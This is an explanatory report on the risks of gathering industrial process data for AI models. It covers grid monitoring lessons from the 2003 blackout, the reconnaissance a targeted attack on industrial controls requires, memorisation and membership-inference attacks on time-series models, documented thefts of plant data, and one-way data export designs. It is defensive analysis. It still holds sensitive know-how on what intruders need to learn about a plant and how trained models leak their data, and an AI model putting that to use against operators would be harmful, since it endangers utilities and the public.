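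FirstEnergy's alarm software had also stalled shortly after 14:14. For over an hour nobody in the control room realised that the computers were malfunctioning, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. A missed failure has the same effect in a plant with an AI monitor, where the absence of alarms can mean either that the machine is healthy or that a sensor has failed.

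An earlier warning from MISO might have changed little. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO authority over it, although the Task Force held that MISO should have issued instructions anyway. FirstEnergy's operators also discounted several warnings they did receive. So the case is good evidence that wrong status data can disable a monitoring tool for hours, but much weaker evidence that the data caused the blackout.

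MISO's own alarms show why context matters. They registered circuit breakers tripping in FirstEnergy's area, but MISO's staff missed them. Operators could not click on an alarm to see which line the breaker belonged to and had to look it up separately.

### NERC's rule on real-time data

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, has a standard on the quality of real-time data. NERC listed the 2003 blackout report as part of the background in its petition for approval of the standard.

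NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010-1) applies to transmission operators, who run the high-voltage lines, and to balancing authorities, who match generation to demand. Both must have a procedure that includes criteria for judging the quality of real-time data and a way to show that quality to control room staff. The procedure must also set out how to work with data suppliers to resolve data problems that affect the operator's assessments of the grid.

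Transmission operators need a similar procedure for the quality of their analysis, which can include state estimation. Both kinds of organisation also need a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software has failed.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of suspect data: values outside a set range, measurements that have not updated in time, and numbers someone typed in over the live reading. The criteria for analysis can include whether a calculation reaches a solution and how far its results differ from the measurements. Checking the analysis is more useful against an error like Stuart–Atlanta. A range check would accept "in service" because it is a valid status for a line, but the wrong status produces a mismatch with the measured flows.

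According to NERC's rationale, the alarm monitor must keep running if the alarm software stalls. FirstEnergy had no such safeguard in 2003. When its main server failed at 14:41, the stalled alarm program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

The standard, now numbered TOP-010-1(i), still appears to be current. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation for the regional reliability body Texas RE, lists standards that recently took effect or will take effect in the next few years. The list includes no replacement for TOP-010. A new version of TOP-003, the standard under which operators specify what data they need, was due to take effect on 1 October 2026.

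TOP-010 does not distinguish between conventional software and machine learning, so its requirements on data and analysis would seem to apply to an AI model that a grid operator used for real-time assessments. A model that predicts transformer failures from last year's historian data would probably fall outside them, because the standard covers real-time data and leaves lower-priority data problems to each company's practices. The standard also covers only the power grid, so a water company or a chemical plant would have to adopt similar requirements voluntarily.

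### Do human review and interlocks absorb the errors?

A plant manager could reply that most of these errors never reach the equipment, because engineers read a model's recommendations before anyone acts on them, and interlocks stop the process if the engineers make a mistake.

This argument is strong for safety but weaker for availability, because an interlock protects the plant by stopping it. In the reactor example, the interlock worked as designed and nobody was hurt, but the plant lost 12 hours.

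Human review can save a great deal of time if it is good. Return to the invented plant with noisy data, where the model raises 99 false alarms and 9 real ones. Suppose that an engineer examines each alarm while the machine runs, and correctly dismisses 66 of the false ones but wrongly dismisses one real one. The crew then carries out 41 inspections:

$$8 \times 72 - (8 + 33) \times 8 = 576 - 328 = 248$$

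Review turns a loss of 216 hours into a gain of 248, more than the model gained on clean data without review. But if the engineer is tired of false alarms and dismisses five of the nine real alarms, the result is a loss of 8 hours. The benefit of review therefore depends on the engineer's attention, which frequent false alarms reduce.

Review does nothing for a failure that the model misses, because no alarm reaches the engineer.

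Human review also works badly when the reviewer relies on the same faulty data as the model, or on a mistaken belief. At 15:09 on the day of the blackout, a MISO operator told the engineer trying to repair the estimator that the Stuart–Atlanta line was in service. The engineer spent about 20 more minutes looking for a solution with the wrong line status. At FirstEnergy, paper charts in the control room kept scrolling after the servers failed, with the pens stuck at the last valid measurement. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

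A telephone call to PJM, the neighbouring grid operator responsible for the Stuart–Atlanta line, resolved the problem. Once PJM had confirmed that the line was out, MISO's staff corrected the model and had a working contingency analysis about ten minutes later. People caught the error only when they had information that did not depend on the faulty data.

CISA and its partners similarly recommend that operators using AI train their staff to check a model's output against other sensors, or against what they can see, hear and feel, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. An engineer with a hand-held thermometer can find out in a minute that a bearing is at 110 °C and the fixed sensor is stuck at 60 °C. No alarm will prompt that check while the model still reports that the machine is healthy, so the plant needs to keep some routine inspections.

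## Why do central stores of process data attract adversaries?

A store that gathers plant data for AI models can contain much of what an intruder needs to learn how to cause a specific kind of harm. An intruder who gets into a plant's control network can often stop something, but making a chosen tank overflow is much harder. The intruder must first find out which of perhaps thousands of values control that tank, what would prevent the overflow, and who would notice it. In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) coined the term process comprehension for this knowledge, meaning an understanding of the physical and computational parts of a system that together deliver its service safely.

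### A two-tank example

Green and colleagues planned an attack on a small water system in their laboratory, which used the kind of controllers and software that utilities buy. They aimed to move water from one tank to another until the second flooded, while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual.

The attackers first had to find the right pump and valve. A controller identifies each input and output by an address, and engineers may add a readable tag and a comment. The copy of the control program on an engineer's workstation had descriptions beside the addresses, but a copy taken from the controller could have only the addresses, which made it extremely difficult to interpret without other documents.

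They then had to learn what might stop the flood. The control program contained one safeguard, but others were mechanical, such as check valves, which let water through in only one direction. These appear on the piping drawings but often not in the control program.

The adversary also had to hide the flood. Operators could see the second tank's level on a local screen, so any false reading had to look normal. A separate sensor on the first tank sent readings to a remote control centre, where a falling level would have revealed the transfer.

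No single source contained all of this, so the researchers drew on the control program, the configuration of the operators' screens, network traffic, piping drawings and the historian's settings, which pair tags with addresses. They say matching these sources to one another was one of the most time-consuming tasks. They argue that without such knowledge, an intruder is unlikely to cause more than a disruption that operators detect at once.

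The example shows how much an intruder has to know even to flood one of two tanks. It doesn't measure how long an outsider would take to learn it, because the researchers attacked a system they already knew. Green and colleagues also expect an intruder to have to start learning again at each facility, since even two waterworks differ in scale, equipment and settings.

### What each kind of data reveals

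Engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, control logic and schematics, stays useful for years after a theft. ASD's ACSC, the Australian centre that later co-led the guidance on AI, expects this data to stay the same for five years and perhaps for 20 or more (*Principles of operational technology cyber security*, 2024). Its example is the knowledge that address 1250 is a circuit breaker. An operator can quickly change a stolen password, but renumbering every breaker would mean reprogramming and retesting the controllers. An intruder with these files can also build and test malware for the plant elsewhere, without setting off its alarms. ASD's ACSC compares such knowledge to a foothold that an intruder keeps in an office network for later use, and thinks it calls for a similar response.

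A single process measurement soon goes out of date, but a year of pressure readings shows the range in which a pumping station normally runs, when demand rises and falls, and how fast the pressure responds when a pump starts. An intruder who wants to send operators false readings needs to know the normal range. Green and colleagues obtained this range from network traffic they had captured earlier.

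Measurements can also be worth stealing for commercial reasons. A chemical company's reactor temperatures, and how long it holds them, may be the recipe for its product. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre notes in *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* (NCSC-UK, 2025) that some attackers steal datasets that would help competitors improve their own processes. Readings can also expose customers. If a factory adds a night shift, its water and electricity suppliers can see the change in their data.

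A model's output may be as sensitive as its input. NCSC-UK counts predictions of equipment performance as operational data, and these predictions would include a maintenance model's list of pumps about to fail. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends as a general rule that operators classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input data.

Poor data hampers intruders as well as engineers. Neither can see a small oscillation that compression has flattened, and a wrong unit misleads both. When a company cleans its data for a model, it removes much of this difficulty for intruders too.

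### What pooling adds

The water company in the earlier example had to reconcile the units and clocks of its three pumping stations before it could train a model. A thief with the raw archives would have to do the same, and also work out which tag belongs to which pump. The cleaned store would save the thief time, because the company's engineers have already done some of the matching that Green and colleagues found so slow.

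Pooling also brings together records that seem harmless apart. NCSC-UK calls this a data aggregation risk and uses the term "latent intelligence" for information an attacker can get only by combining the records. An asset list might show that a station has one large pump of a certain make. A purchase record might show that a replacement takes 40 weeks, and the historian might show that the pump never stops in summer. The three departments that keep these records may each see no reason to protect their own.

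Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with repair records because its models learn from both. According to NCSC-UK, deep knowledge of a system lets attackers prolong disruption by targeting equipment that is slow to replace. Records of ten pump failures in five years may be too few to train a good model, but an attacker can still use them to find out which repair took longest.

A single theft from a central store can give an intruder the material for understanding every site, though they still have to work through each one separately. The stolen data can also show which sites use the same device. Green and colleagues think simple attacks might work across an organisation that has installed one device everywhere.

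A central store also needs connections to every plant that feeds it and to the business network where analysts work. If these connections allow traffic back into a plant, for instance so that a model can change set points, attackers could use the store to reach the plant. Sending data only outward would close that route, but the data in the store would be just as useful to a thief.

### A trained model as a second copy

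CISA and its partners warn that a model may store process measurements "statistically" for longer than they would otherwise be kept. A company that deletes its measurements after training may therefore still have some of them in the model.

Some of this information is there for anyone who copies the files. Engineers commonly rescale each input $x$ before training, for example with

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

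When engineers train a model on min-max scaled sensor readings, they have to save each sensor's minimum and maximum, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, to use the model on new readings. Anyone who obtains the model files can therefore see the range of every sensor in the training data. If a linear soft sensor estimates purity from temperature, its slope is the estimated change in purity per degree. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by looking up the most similar past cases, contains the training records themselves.

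A neural network has no list of what it has memorised, so researchers query it to find out. In a membership inference attack, they try to establish whether a particular record was in the training data.

Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, attacked models that fill gaps in energy-meter data from London homes and from buildings around the world. The attacker hides part of a series and asks two models to fill it in: the target and a reference model that has not trained on the private data. If their errors are $L_T$ and $L_R$, the score is

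$$R = \frac{L_T}{L_R}$$

A low ratio suggests that the target has seen the series before, because a merely predictable day would be easy for both models.

The attack's reported score is the probability that it rates a random series from the training data as more likely to be training data than a random series from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored between 0.65 and 0.77 against four kinds of model trained from scratch, and between 0.85 and 0.90 against models trained on public data and then fine-tuned on private data. An attack that used only the target model's error never scored above 0.55. An operator who fine-tunes a supplier's general model on its own plant data could face the higher risk seen in the fine-tuned models, if the attacker also has the supplier's original model.

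The team then tested whether a model could reveal when consumption peaked during a hidden period. They removed 12 hours of a household's half-hourly readings, had the model reconstruct them, and counted a reconstructed peak as correct if it fell within an hour of a real one. Models trained on those households found 87–92% of the hidden peaks, and 75–80% of the peaks they produced were real. Models of the same design trained on other households found only 48–57%, and 40–45% of the peaks they produced were real. Ordinary household routine therefore explains part of the success, and memorisation probably explains the rest. The result may overstate how well the attack works, because the team used only series on which membership inference had already worked. The attacker also had the readings on either side of the gap, and learned when consumption peaked but not necessarily the missing values.

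Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, attacked forecasting models trained on brain recordings or on the electricity use of Portuguese customers. The paper calls these customers households, but many were probably businesses, because it excluded any whose average usage was below 200 kW, which is far more than a home uses. Attacks to determine whether a model had trained on a given person's or customer's data were often perfect. They worked better on the brain recordings than on the electricity data, where daily routines overlap.

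These attacks are powerful because they combine many records from one source. If each of 100 independent records were 1.1 times as likely to come from a customer in the training data as from one outside it, the combined odds would be $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000 to 1. Records from the same meter overlap, so the real gain is smaller. Johansson and colleagues also found that models leaked more when they had trained on fewer people or customers, so a company with only three pumping stations may be more exposed.

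Membership inference by itself is of little use against a plant. The attacker must already have the records, such as a pump's readings, and gains almost nothing by confirming that the operator trained a model on them. By contrast, confirming that a patient's brain recording was in a training set may breach the patient's privacy. For a plant, the results matter more as a sign of memorisation, which other attacks might exploit.

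*TS-Inverse* (2025) describes a more direct attack on federated learning. In federated learning, several sites train a shared model by exchanging adjustments to it, called gradients, while each site keeps its own readings. The attacker makes up a series of readings, calculates the gradient it would produce, and alters the series until that gradient matches the one a site has sent. In forecasting, the input and the target are both readings, so the attacker tries to recover both. The attack requires gradients from training, so it would not work with only the finished model.

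The experiments with meters and brain recordings are good evidence that time-series models memorise some of their training data. An operator therefore has reason to guard a model file as closely as the data behind it. But nobody in these experiments rebuilt years of readings from a finished model, so they are weak evidence that a thief could use one to recover the data in a plant's historian.

### Do language models make stolen files easier to interpret?

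Language models can explain ordinary computer code and add comments to it. Green and colleagues describe a control program without names or comments as the worst case for an attacker. A language model could plausibly save an intruder time by labelling such a program or matching its addresses to a supplier's manual, but this is still conjecture.

Reports of intrusions have not settled whether language models help attackers understand a plant from its files. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* covers a 2026 review by Dragos, an industrial security company. Dragos found that several state-aligned groups had begun collecting configuration and alarm files to learn how control loops work. The article does not attribute any of this to language models. A better test would be to give two groups of engineers the same files from an unfamiliar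 plant, let only one group use a language model, and compare their speed and mistakes.

The gain may be limited. A language model can't find a check valve in a control program that doesn't mention it. NCSC-UK notes that older plants often differ from their original designs, so a model that reads a drawing correctly may still be wrong about the plant. Made-up answers are also a problem for an intruder who has one chance to act unnoticed.

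The operator's own language model could help an intruder more than a public one could. If an assistant on the business network can search engineering files, an intruder with a stolen employee account might ask it which breaker supplies a substation. This is also conjecture, but a company can easily check what an ordinary account can get from its assistant.

### Does centralising the data really raise the risk?

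Many attacks on industrial companies need no process data. Ransomware encrypts a plant's Windows computers whether or not the attacker knows what the plant makes. According to Help Net Security, Dragos counted more than 3,300 industrial organisations affected by ransomware groups in 2025, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers. Process data matters for targeted physical damage, which takes more skill and is probably much rarer. An operator with an exposed remote-access gateway should fix that before addressing the risk of stolen process data.

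A central store can still make a crude attack worse, even if the attacker never looks at the data. Help Net Security reports that ransomware often disrupted operations through systems at the boundary of the plant network, including servers that ran historian functions. If several sites depend on one such server, all of them can lose their AI models when it fails.

Another objection is that the data is already scattered. ASD's ACSC tells operators to ask whether vendors, service technicians and consultants have copies, and whether files are stored in emails, on laptops or in the cloud. It says adversaries frequently don't need to enter the more protected OT systems to get all the data they need. The groups in the Dragos review also sought engineering workstations. The objection is convincing for engineering files but weaker for process measurements, because a contractor who once serviced a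 pump is unlikely to have ten years of readings from every site.

Defenders also need information in one place. NCSC-UK advises operators to keep a "definitive record" of their OT systems so they can assess risks and choose suitable protections, but warns that this record will be a "high-value target". It accepts that an IT system may be the better place for sensitive files if the OT network can't support adequate controls. A single store makes it easier to see who has read what. Dragos, which sells monitoring, estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks have any monitoring.

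Whether one guarded store is safer than many copies depends on what each copy contains. The probabilities here are invented. If ten places each have a full copy of the data, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

A single store with a 5% chance of a breach each year would be much safer, even though it attracts more attackers. But if each of the ten places holds only its own site's data, breaches expose an average of 0.2 sites a year. The central store would expose an average of 0.5, and a breach there would expose all ten sites at once.

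This comparison assumes that the company deletes the old copies. An AI project usually can't do that with process measurements, because the operators at each site still need their historian. With a 2% risk at the site and a 5% risk at the centre, the chance that a thief gets a given site's data in a year rises from 2% to

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 6.9\%$$

Green and colleagues recommend reducing the number of repositories, and ASD's ACSC advises keeping critical OT data in a protected repository, separate from the corporate network and the internet. A company can follow this advice with its engineering files by moving them into one protected repository and deleting the copies on laptops and in email. A central store of process measurements, however, is nearly always an extra copy, so the company has to decide whether the AI model is worth the added risk.

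## What industrial data has been stolen, and what was it used for?

Intruders have been stealing data about industrial plants for more than a decade. In the cases below, they took mostly engineering configuration data, such as diagrams, manuals and controller files, and few process measurements. The US government believes that some of them were preparing for sabotage. No account below links the stolen data to physical damage, so the evidence for its purpose is which files the intruders chose and what they did afterwards.

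### The gas pipeline intrusions

In December 2011, employees of US gas pipeline companies began receiving emails designed to trick them into opening malicious files. Some of the emails ended with the name, title and phone number of a real official at the company. *Chinese Gas Pipeline Intrusion Campaign, 2011 to 2013*, a 2021 advisory from CISA and the FBI, attributes the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers.

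The hackers targeted 23 pipeline operators. They broke into 13 and came close at three more. Investigators could not tell how far the hackers had got at the other seven, often because logs were missing.

Once inside, the hackers searched document repositories for words beginning with "SCAD", which would find anything labelled SCADA. They took staff lists, usernames and passwords, system manuals, details of remote terminal unit sites, and the phone numbers of dial-up modems connected directly to control systems. Most of this is useful for getting in, and an intruder could learn much about how a pipeline works only from the manuals and site details.

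They also compromised remote-access channels, including systems designed to transfer data between the corporate and control networks. An operator needs the same kind of link to feed plant data to an AI model in its offices.

According to CISA, the hackers reached the SCADA networks of several companies and could have posed as legitimate operators. Investigators found no attempt to change how the pipelines ran, but missing logs make this less certain.

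CISA and the FBI think that the hackers wanted access for future operations, and that the campaign was ultimately meant to help China develop ways to damage or disrupt pipelines. The agencies base this on the hackers' methods and the data they stole. One victim had set up a decoy store of fake documents. The hackers copied the files that seemed to be about SCADA within 15 minutes of those files being available, and ignored the financial and business files. This is one company's account of one decoy, but it is hard to reconcile with ordinary commercial spying. It doesn't show whether China planned an attack or only wanted to be able to carry one out.

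Some of the stolen information, such as passwords, soon lost its value, but a stolen system manual would still have been accurate. After one company removed the intruder and reset all its passwords, its network engineers began to get phone calls from a man who claimed to be running a national survey on cybersecurity and asked about their firewalls and intrusion detection. CISA and the FBI believe he was connected with the hackers, who would have needed a new way in.

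### Volt Typhoon

The US government also attributes the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies, confirms that the group broke into the IT networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. It had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

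In the most detailed case, intruders connected to the network of a water and wastewater organisation with an administrator's credentials. Over nine months they moved to a file server, to a domain controller (the computer that holds everyone's login details), and to a server for managing virtual machines that was next to OT equipment. There they looked through a list of saved remote-login sessions, which potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

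In what appears to be the same case, the intruders zipped files from the file server and probably sent them out. The files included diagrams and documents about SCADA systems, relays and switchgear. The organisation kept copies on an ordinary server, so the intruders could get them without entering the control network.

The agencies assess "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon is positioning itself on IT networks so that it can move to OT and disrupt it. They cite its choice of targets and its behaviour. Once the group has working accounts, it does very little except explore the network and check that it can still get in. In one compromise it probably copied the login database from three domain controllers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords current. China denies any involvement, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems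 for 10 months*.

In one confirmed case, the group reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies say such access could have allowed it to disrupt energy or water controls, for example. As of early 2024, the security vendor Dragos had not seen the group disrupt an industrial control system, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*.

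Accounts differ on how often Volt Typhoon steals plant data. The agencies say that they, like industry, have seen the group explore networks but not take data out, which can be true only if the login databases and the water organisation's files are not counted. But Dragos told SecurityWeek that it had often seen the group take data from geographic information systems, the mapping software in which a utility records where its lines and substations are. Fortune (2024) reports one such case from Dragos, in which the group broke into the emergency services network of a large US city, apparently for geographical information, but did not reach its operational network. The agencies and Dragos may have investigated different victims.

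### The intrusion at Littleton

The best-known victim is a small Massachusetts utility, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments. In November 2023 the FBI phoned to say that it was one of about 200 infrastructure organisations that Volt Typhoon had compromised. Nick Lawler of the utility first thought the call was a scam, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade body. Littleton generates no electricity and is not part of the bulk power system, so he did not understand why the federal government would prioritise it or offer it free help.

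The intruders had been in the network since February 2023. Press reports say they were there for more than 300 days, but that Friday was only 289 days after 1 February. The longer figure probably includes the month or so after the call, when federal officials left the intruders in place to watch them.

It is fairly clear that the intruders copied something and were interested in OT documents, but nobody has published a list of the files. Dragos, which was already installing its monitoring product at Littleton, told SecurityWeek that the intruders were "aiming to exfiltrate" data on OT operating procedures and the layout of the grid. The Record reports that Dragos found evidence of stolen data but could not share much because of continuing police work. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid* (2025), a marketing document, says the stolen data included no sensitive customer information.

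Accounts also differ on how close the intruders came to the equipment. Lawler described a flat network, in which an administrator's credentials opened everything, and said the utility later rebuilt it from scratch with CISA's help. But according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of an article in the magazine of that name, the separation between Littleton's networks kept the intruders out of its OT. Lawler's description is the better evidence because the utility ran the network, and Dragos also lists mixed IT and OT traffic among the utility's earlier problems. However, a flat network means only that the intruders could have reached the OT, and Dragos places them "close to" it.

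A year later, Lawler said the intrusion had caused no negative consequences for the utility or the people it serves.

### AZURITE and engineering workstations

In its review of 2025, Dragos named a new group, AZURITE, that steals OT data from engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to write and change control programs. A workstation is a better source than a controller for understanding a plant, because the workstation's copy of a program is more likely to have descriptions beside the addresses.

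AZURITE took network diagrams, alarm data and process information, according to a press release from Dragos. A summary on longform.social adds configuration and project files. It lists victims in manufacturing, defence, the car industry, electricity, and oil and gas, across the United States, Europe, Taiwan, Japan and Australia. It also reports an overlap with Flax Typhoon, which other researchers track as a Chinese group.

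Alarm data can reveal the point at which an operator gets a warning. An intruder who knows that a tank's alarm sounds at 90% can plan to keep the displayed level at 85%. The same data has innocent uses, such as finding alarms that go off too often, so a company might well include it in an AI model's training data.

Dragos believes that AZURITE is very probably preparing for attacks in a future geopolitical conflict. Process information is also useful to competitors, and several of the industries on the list have designs and methods worth copying. *Launched*, Dragos' announcement of the review, therefore goes too far in describing the stolen operational intelligence as "only useful for disrupting operations". However, the theft of an electricity company's alarm settings is harder to explain as commercial spying.

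Dragos's view of AZURITE is plausible because the US agencies reached a similar view of the pipeline hackers and Volt Typhoon. But the agencies were assessing other intrusions, and Dragos sells protection against groups like AZURITE. Its account of what AZURITE took deserves more confidence than its account of why. Dragos describes long-term access and theft, and treats disruption as a later possibility.

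Dragos also reports that some groups now divide the work. While responding to incidents at US electricity and water utilities, it saw a group it calls SYLVANITE break in and steal login credentials. SYLVANITE passes its access to VOLTZITE, Dragos's name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. According to longform.social, such an arrangement cuts the time between a break-in and readiness to operate from weeks to days. The second group would not have to break in, but it would still have to find the right files and work out what they mean.

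### What criminals leak and sell

Ransomware gangs often copy a victim's files before encrypting them, and threaten to publish them. Researchers at Mandiant, a security company, examined such leaks from 2021. *Research Findings* (Kapellman Zafra) reports that one in seven leaks from industrial organisations was likely to expose sensitive OT documents, including network and engineering diagrams and pictures of operator panels.

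Mandiant started with about 3,000 leaks, at least 1,300 of them from organisations that use OT, according to CPO Magazine's *One in Seven Ransomware Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*. It then examined about 70 over several months, B2B Cyber Security reports. Industrial Cyber's *Mandiant reveals that multifaceted extortion leaks represent a risk* describes the selection as "semi-random".

Ten of the 70 sampled leaks, or one in seven, contained such documents. Even if the sample had been fully random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 24%. One in seven of all 1,300 leaks would be about 186, but a semi-random sample is a weak basis for that estimate. Victims who paid the ransom may also be missing, because a gang that has been paid has less reason to publish.

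Some of the leaked files would have been very useful to an attacker. B2B Cyber Security lists backups of Siemens controller projects from a train manufacturer. A leak from the operator of a hydroelectric plant contained the names, email addresses and user rights of IT, maintenance and operations staff, along with some of their passwords. The gangs used these files for extortion and may have had no interest in the plants, but once the files were public, anyone could download them.

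The one-in-seven figure measures exposure in 2021 and is too old to use as a current rate. Applying it to Dragos's figure for ransomware in 2025 would be a mistake, because that figure counts victims, not leaks.

A thief can also get the files of several utilities at once from a contractor. The blog post *Hackers stole data from multiple electric utilities in recent ransomware attack* (Dissent, 2022) quotes a CNN report about Sargent & Lundy, a Chicago engineering firm that has designed more than 900 power stations. According to a memo CNN obtained, hackers stole data belonging to multiple electric utilities from the firm in October 2022. The firm held sensitive project data for its work and had become a central store for its customers, so the utilities could lose that data without making a security mistake themselves.

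In January 2026 a seller on a dark-web forum offered files, claiming to have taken them from another contractor, Pickett and Associates. The Florida firm designs power lines and surveys them from the air. According to ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach*, the seller was offering 892 files, about 139 GB, relating to Tampa Electric Company, Duke Energy Florida and American Electric Power. The seller asked for 6.5 bitcoin, a little under $600,000.

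The theft remains a claim. *Cyber-Crook Claims Data Was Stolen From Major Utilities*, published by Today's General Counsel, noted that nobody had independently confirmed it, and Pickett declined to comment, according to Red Hot Cyber. The seller offered samples to potential buyers, which makes it less likely that the seller invented everything, but a few genuine files would not prove that the rest are genuine or recent.

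TechRadar's *Hackers claim breach of engineering firm* quotes the seller's description of the collection as "real, operational engineering data from active projects". More than 800 of the files are supposedly aerial laser scans, which show terrain, trees, towers and cables. Such scans could help someone choose which tower to attack, much like the mapping data that Dragos says Volt Typhoon collects, but they would not reveal a relay's settings.

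### Reading data from the controllers

Attackers can also read data from controllers. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were doing this to Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. According to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet. They then use AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, that can read and write a controller's memory, configuration data and control program.

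The agencies assess that the attackers are "likely" using their read access to understand the target and prepare for later write operations that could disrupt it. Of the official statements on these cases, this one most directly links reading live plant data to planned disruption, though it is still a judgement about intent. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

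The agencies say AI reduces the skill and time needed to write the scripts, which is a separate problem from working out what the data means.

An attacker who can read a controller every minute for several months can build their own historian for that plant. Securing the company's central data store would not prevent this. But the attacker would have to repeat the work at every site, and would start without the years of past readings that a central store may hold.

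### Disruption without stolen data

Earlier in 2026, attackers disrupted US water and energy organisations, with no sign that they had first run a long campaign to steal data. CISA issued guidance about these attacks on 7 April, and Tom's Hardware (2026) links the alert to the recent US and Israeli military action against Iran.

Secure IoT Office (2026), a website that summarised the advisory on the day it appeared, reports that hackers affiliated with Iran had been attacking internet-exposed Rockwell Automation controllers since at least March. Several victims suffered operational disruption and financial losses. The site is a weak source for the scale of the harm, but it explains that the attackers got in because the controllers were reachable and poorly protected.

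These attacks support the view of Green and colleagues that an intruder can cause a crude disruption without knowing much about the process. They also make the lack of damage in the theft cases less reassuring. The attackers in the spring of 2026 apparently wanted an immediate effect. If the US agencies are right that Volt Typhoon is saving its access for a crisis, one would expect years of theft and exploration with no visible effect in the plant.

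### Stores built for AI

Where investigators identified the source of the stolen data, it was a document repository, a file server, an engineering workstation or a controller, not a store built for AI. These cases therefore support only by analogy the warning from CISA and its partners that centralised training data could help an attacker.

The analogy is good for engineering files. The pipeline hackers searched for documents about SCADA, and Volt Typhoon took such documents from a file server on the IT side. A company that copies its diagrams, asset lists and tag descriptions into an AI platform on the business network creates a very similar target. The Sargent & Lundy theft also shows that one break-in can expose data from several utilities when one organisation holds it all.

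The analogy is weaker for process measurements. The accounts of stolen data repeatedly mention passwords, manuals, diagrams and maps, but none mentions years of pressure or flow readings. The "process information" that AZURITE took may include some of these readings. Thieves may care less about measurements than defenders fear, or they may have found few large collections of them on the networks they entered. The second explanation would stop applying as more companies build such collections for AI.

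These cases also do not show that AI stores are safe. The pipeline campaign took place long before most companies had such a store. Investigators often lacked the logs to establish what the intruders had read, and at Littleton they have not released the details. A phrase such as "data on OT systems" could cover a folder of drawings or an export from a historian.

An operator could get better evidence by repeating the pipeline company's experiment, placing decoy process measurements next to decoy engineering files in its AI data store. If an intruder got in, the order in which they copied the files would indicate which kind of data they valued more.

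## How can models get process data without exposing it?

A model that forecasts pump failures needs readings from the pumps, but it may not need a connection into the plant, a copy of every reading, or the pumps' names and addresses. An operator can withhold each of these separately, though doing so reduces accuracy, adds work or causes delay.

### Sending data out of the plant

Suppose the water company runs its model at head office. In the simplest design, the model's server logs in to each station's historian every minute and fetches the new readings. Each station needs an account for the server and a firewall rule that admits it. An intruder who takes over the server can use both.

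In a push-based design, the station opens the connection and sends its readings out. In a brokered design, the station sends them to a broker, a server in the demilitarised zone from which the model collects them. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer these designs because they give the AI system no standing access to the plant. For data that must reach the business network, the agencies also recommend an audited staging buffer, a holding area where the operator can record what leaves.

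Pushing data out through an ordinary firewall still lets some traffic in, because the receiving server has to acknowledge the data. If the station's software handles these replies badly, an intruder on the receiving server could exploit the flaw. This is a much narrower opening than a login to the historian, but a mistake in the firewall rules can widen it.

The main drawback is delay. If a station sends a batch every 15 minutes and the buffer holds it for another five, a reading can be 20 minutes old when it reaches the model. That delay makes no difference to a model that warns of generator failure 30 days ahead, but it is too long for a soft sensor that estimates purity every minute.

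### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, removes the return path. In a typical design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the plant's side to the other side, which has only a light detector. No software flaw or wrong setting can make the detector transmit. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, lists data diodes among the tools for dividing OT networks.

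The receiver can't request a missing packet of data. The sender can number the packets so that the receiver can at least detect a gap, and it can send each packet twice. If 1% of packets go missing at random, sending two copies reduces the loss to 0.01%. An hour-long fault blocks both copies, and somebody at the station then has to send that hour's readings again.

A diode also stops any model from writing to the plant, so an operator would have to read the model's recommendation and enter the new set point by hand. This is slower, but it provides the human check that CISA and ASD's ACSC want on AI that controls equipment.

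### Running the model on site

A model that runs inside the plant can make predictions without sending readings outside, and it keeps working when the link to head office fails. CISA advises operators to design each network zone so that its critical functions depend as little as possible on outside networks. A plant that relies on a soft sensor in the cloud goes against that advice.

Running a model at each site adds hardware and labour costs, because ten sites need ten computers and someone has to maintain the model on each. The company also needs a way to deliver retrained models. For security software that relies on a vendor's servers, CISA recommends a staging server in the demilitarised zone. This server downloads updates and passes them on, so plant computers don't exchange data with the vendor directly. The same arrangement would suit model files. At a site with no connection, staff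 have to carry the file in on a memory stick or disk. CISA calls such media a significant route for attackers and tells operators to verify the digital signatures on the data first.

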